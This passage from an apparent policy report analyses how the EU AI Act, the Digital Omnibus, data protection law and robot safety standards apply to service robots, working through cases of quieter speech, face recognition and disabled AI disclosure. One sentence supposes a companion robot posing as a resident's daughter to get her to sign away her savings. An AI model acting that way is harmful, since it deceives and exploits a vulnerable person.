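The EU's AI Act distinguishes the *provider*, who develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, who uses it in their work. For a robot, these are usually the maker and the owner. The Act bans a few uses of AI, and most of the duties it imposes apply to uses it classes as *high-risk*.

The deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. An employer must also inform the affected workers before using the system at work. A similar duty would do little for the nurses at MultiCare, who complained that they had no say about Moxi, because it would require their employer to inform them but not to consult them.

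A deployer takes on the provider's duties in three situations:

- They put their own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- They substantially modify a high-risk system, and it remains high-risk.
- They change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The third situation is the most useful for robots, because an owner can give a robot a new purpose without changing its motors or brakes. But it would not have covered everything the San Francisco charity did, since a new patrol route past a row of tents can do harm without making the robot a high-risk system.

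In July 2026, the EU postponed many of these duties with an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives its full title, which shows that it amends the Machinery Regulation as well as the AI Act. The main dates for robots are now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI |
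| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk uses, including biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices |

Accounts of the Omnibus differ on machinery. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists it among the products with a deadline of August 2028. But EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from a French body concerned with workplace risks, quotes the provision that moves machinery to a different section of the AI Act. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) says this takes AI in machinery outside the direct scope of the Act's high-risk rules. The quoted text is better evidence, so a maker shouldn't assume it has until 2028. The Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027.

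The European Commission still has to write the health and safety requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, the German standards commission. The Machinery Regulation mostly addresses the companies that make and sell machines, whereas the AI Act also places duties on deployers. If the Commission carries over only the technical requirements, a hospital that owns a robot could lose its specific duties to oversee the robot's safety software and keep the logs. General workplace law would fill part of the gap, but it would not cover patients and visitors.

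Robots must still follow the rest of the AI Act after the move. A sweeper that identifies people by their faces is high-risk because that use is high-risk whether or not the software is in a machine. A robot that is legally a medical device follows the rules and dates for medical devices.

### Bystanders and their faces

Under EU data protection law, the *controller*, who decides why and how to use personal data, has to justify using it. Van der Schoor and colleagues presume that a robot's manufacturer is the controller. For most of the robots discussed here, the owner seems a better candidate. If a city decides that its sweepers should look for potholes, the city has chosen the purpose and should answer to the people in the pictures they take. The manufacturer may share the role of controller if it uses the pictures itself, for example to train its next model.

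The controller may keep the images only as long as the purpose requires. Van der Schoor and colleagues recommend a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and how to reduce them. The law requires one for large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public area, which could well include monitoring by a city's fleet of sweepers.

Face recognition is subject to stricter rules, even if the sweeper uses the same camera as before. An ordinary picture of a pedestrian is personal data if somebody could identify her. Once software measures her face to work out who she is, the result is biometric data, and the public interest in clean streets no longer justifies processing it. The city would need her explicit consent or one of a few other grounds, such as a specific law that serves a substantial public interest.

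### Voluntary standards

The laws leave many details to technical standards, which are voluntary but can have legal effects. If a maker follows a European standard that the Commission has officially recognised, the authorities presume that its machine meets the matching legal requirements. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers not to wait for such standards under the new machinery rules, but to assess risks by current technical standards and the state of science. ITHome notes that a voluntary Chinese national standard becomes binding in practice once a regulation refers to it, as the draft on identity codes does.

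ISO 13482:2014 is the international safety standard for personal care robots, which include mobile servants, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. It does not cover crowds, unspoken social norms or misbehaviour by people. Van der Schoor and colleagues attribute these gaps to how little researchers understood about human-robot interaction when the standard was published. The omission is a practical problem because crowds and vandalism came up several times in the Brussels workshops.

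The international standards body ISO has been preparing a revision that extends the standard to service robots in general, so a city or hospital should ask which edition the maker used. A revision could fairly easily require makers to test a robot in crowds of different densities and publish the results. Unspoken norms are harder to standardise because they vary from one pavement to the next. The standard could instead require makers to learn them by watching how people move at the site and asking those who have trouble getting past.

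BS 8611:2023, the current edition of the British guide, comes closer to a code of conduct. It recommends that designers look for ethical hazards as they would for sharp edges, then assess the risk to the people involved and try to reduce it. These hazards include deception, loss of privacy and over-reliance on a robot. A maker can ignore the recommendations without breaking any law, but an owner with enough buying power could make them binding by writing them into the purchase contract.

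### Three changes an owner might make

Suppose three owners change their robots in 2027. A hospital makes its delivery robot speak more quietly, a city turns on face recognition in a street sweeper, and a care home turns off the message saying that its companion robot is a machine. The table gives the likely results.

| Change | EU | China | Where the law is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quieter speech | Free within the maker's range, conditional if the sound is a safety warning | Apparently free, if people can still recognise and stop the robot | How loud a polite robot should be, and who on the ward decides |
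| Face recognition | Barred for ordinary city purposes, conditional for a few police purposes | Conditional on public security and clear signs | Whether the city may buy a sweeper with the function installed but switched off |
| No disclosure | Barred for the maker, unclear for the care home | Barred for developers under the guidelines, and the planned standard would make it mandatory in humanoids | Whether an owner who disables the message breaks the law |

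The hospital can turn down the robot's "I have a delivery for you" message whenever it likes. If the robot came with a volume control, the maker planned for this change, and the hospital doesn't become a manufacturer by making it. But the maker should have set a minimum volume for the warning before the robot moves. If the hospital gets round that minimum by cutting a wire, it has to consider whether it has made a substantial modification and so become a manufacturer. This matches the division proposed earlier for hospital wards.

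Whether the city may use face recognition depends on the purpose. The AI Act bans live face recognition in public places for law enforcement, with exceptions such as searching for a kidnapping victim, preventing an imminent threat to life or finding a suspect in certain serious crimes. The exceptions don't cover littering. Even when an exception applies, the police need a national law that allows the use and, except in urgent cases, prior permission from a court or an independent authority.

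If the city wants to recognise faces for a purpose other than law enforcement, such as spotting people barred from a park, this ban does not apply, but data protection law does. Passers-by have not given explicit consent, and a general wish for orderly parks is not a specific law, so the city should leave the function off.

If a country did pass such a law, the sweeper would be a high-risk system. The city would become the provider if the maker had sold the sweeper only for cleaning, because the city would have changed its purpose, but would remain a deployer if the maker had designed and documented the function. If the system went into service after the duties start in December 2027, at least two competent people would normally have to confirm a match before the city acted on it. An unfortunate effect of the delay is that a city that switched the function on in January 2027 could put off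 these duties until August 2030, the deadline for older systems meant for public authorities, unless the system's design changed significantly after the start date. None of this requires a public vote like the one California's AB 481 requires for police equipment.

In China, the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 allows equipment that identifies people in public places if it is necessary for public security and there are prominent signs. Using the results for anything else requires each person's separate consent. The planned standard for humanoids would not add to these requirements.

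The care home's change shows the clearest gap in the EU rules. Under the AI Act, the provider must design the system so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It may be obvious to a nurse but not to a resident with dementia who hears the robot's voice in the dark. According to the Act's preamble, providers should consider vulnerable groups when the system is meant for them. But this duty falls on the provider, and the rule that turns a deployer into a provider applies to high-risk systems. A companion robot that makes small talk is probably not one, so the care home would probably not take on the duty.

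Other laws may still apply to the care home. The AI Act bans anyone from using AI to exploit people's age or disability in a way that distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban would apply if the robot pretended to be a resident's daughter to get the resident to sign away her savings, but it is unlikely to apply if the home only wanted to spare residents a repetitive announcement. National care rules, which differ between countries, may also require honesty towards residents.

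The EU could close the gap by holding anyone who disables a compulsory disclosure responsible. Until then, the maker can lock the setting, just as it can stop the owner from editing part of a language model's instructions. The maker should still let the home replace the spoken message with a label or a light, because otherwise a home that finds the message annoying has a reason to look for a way to remove it.
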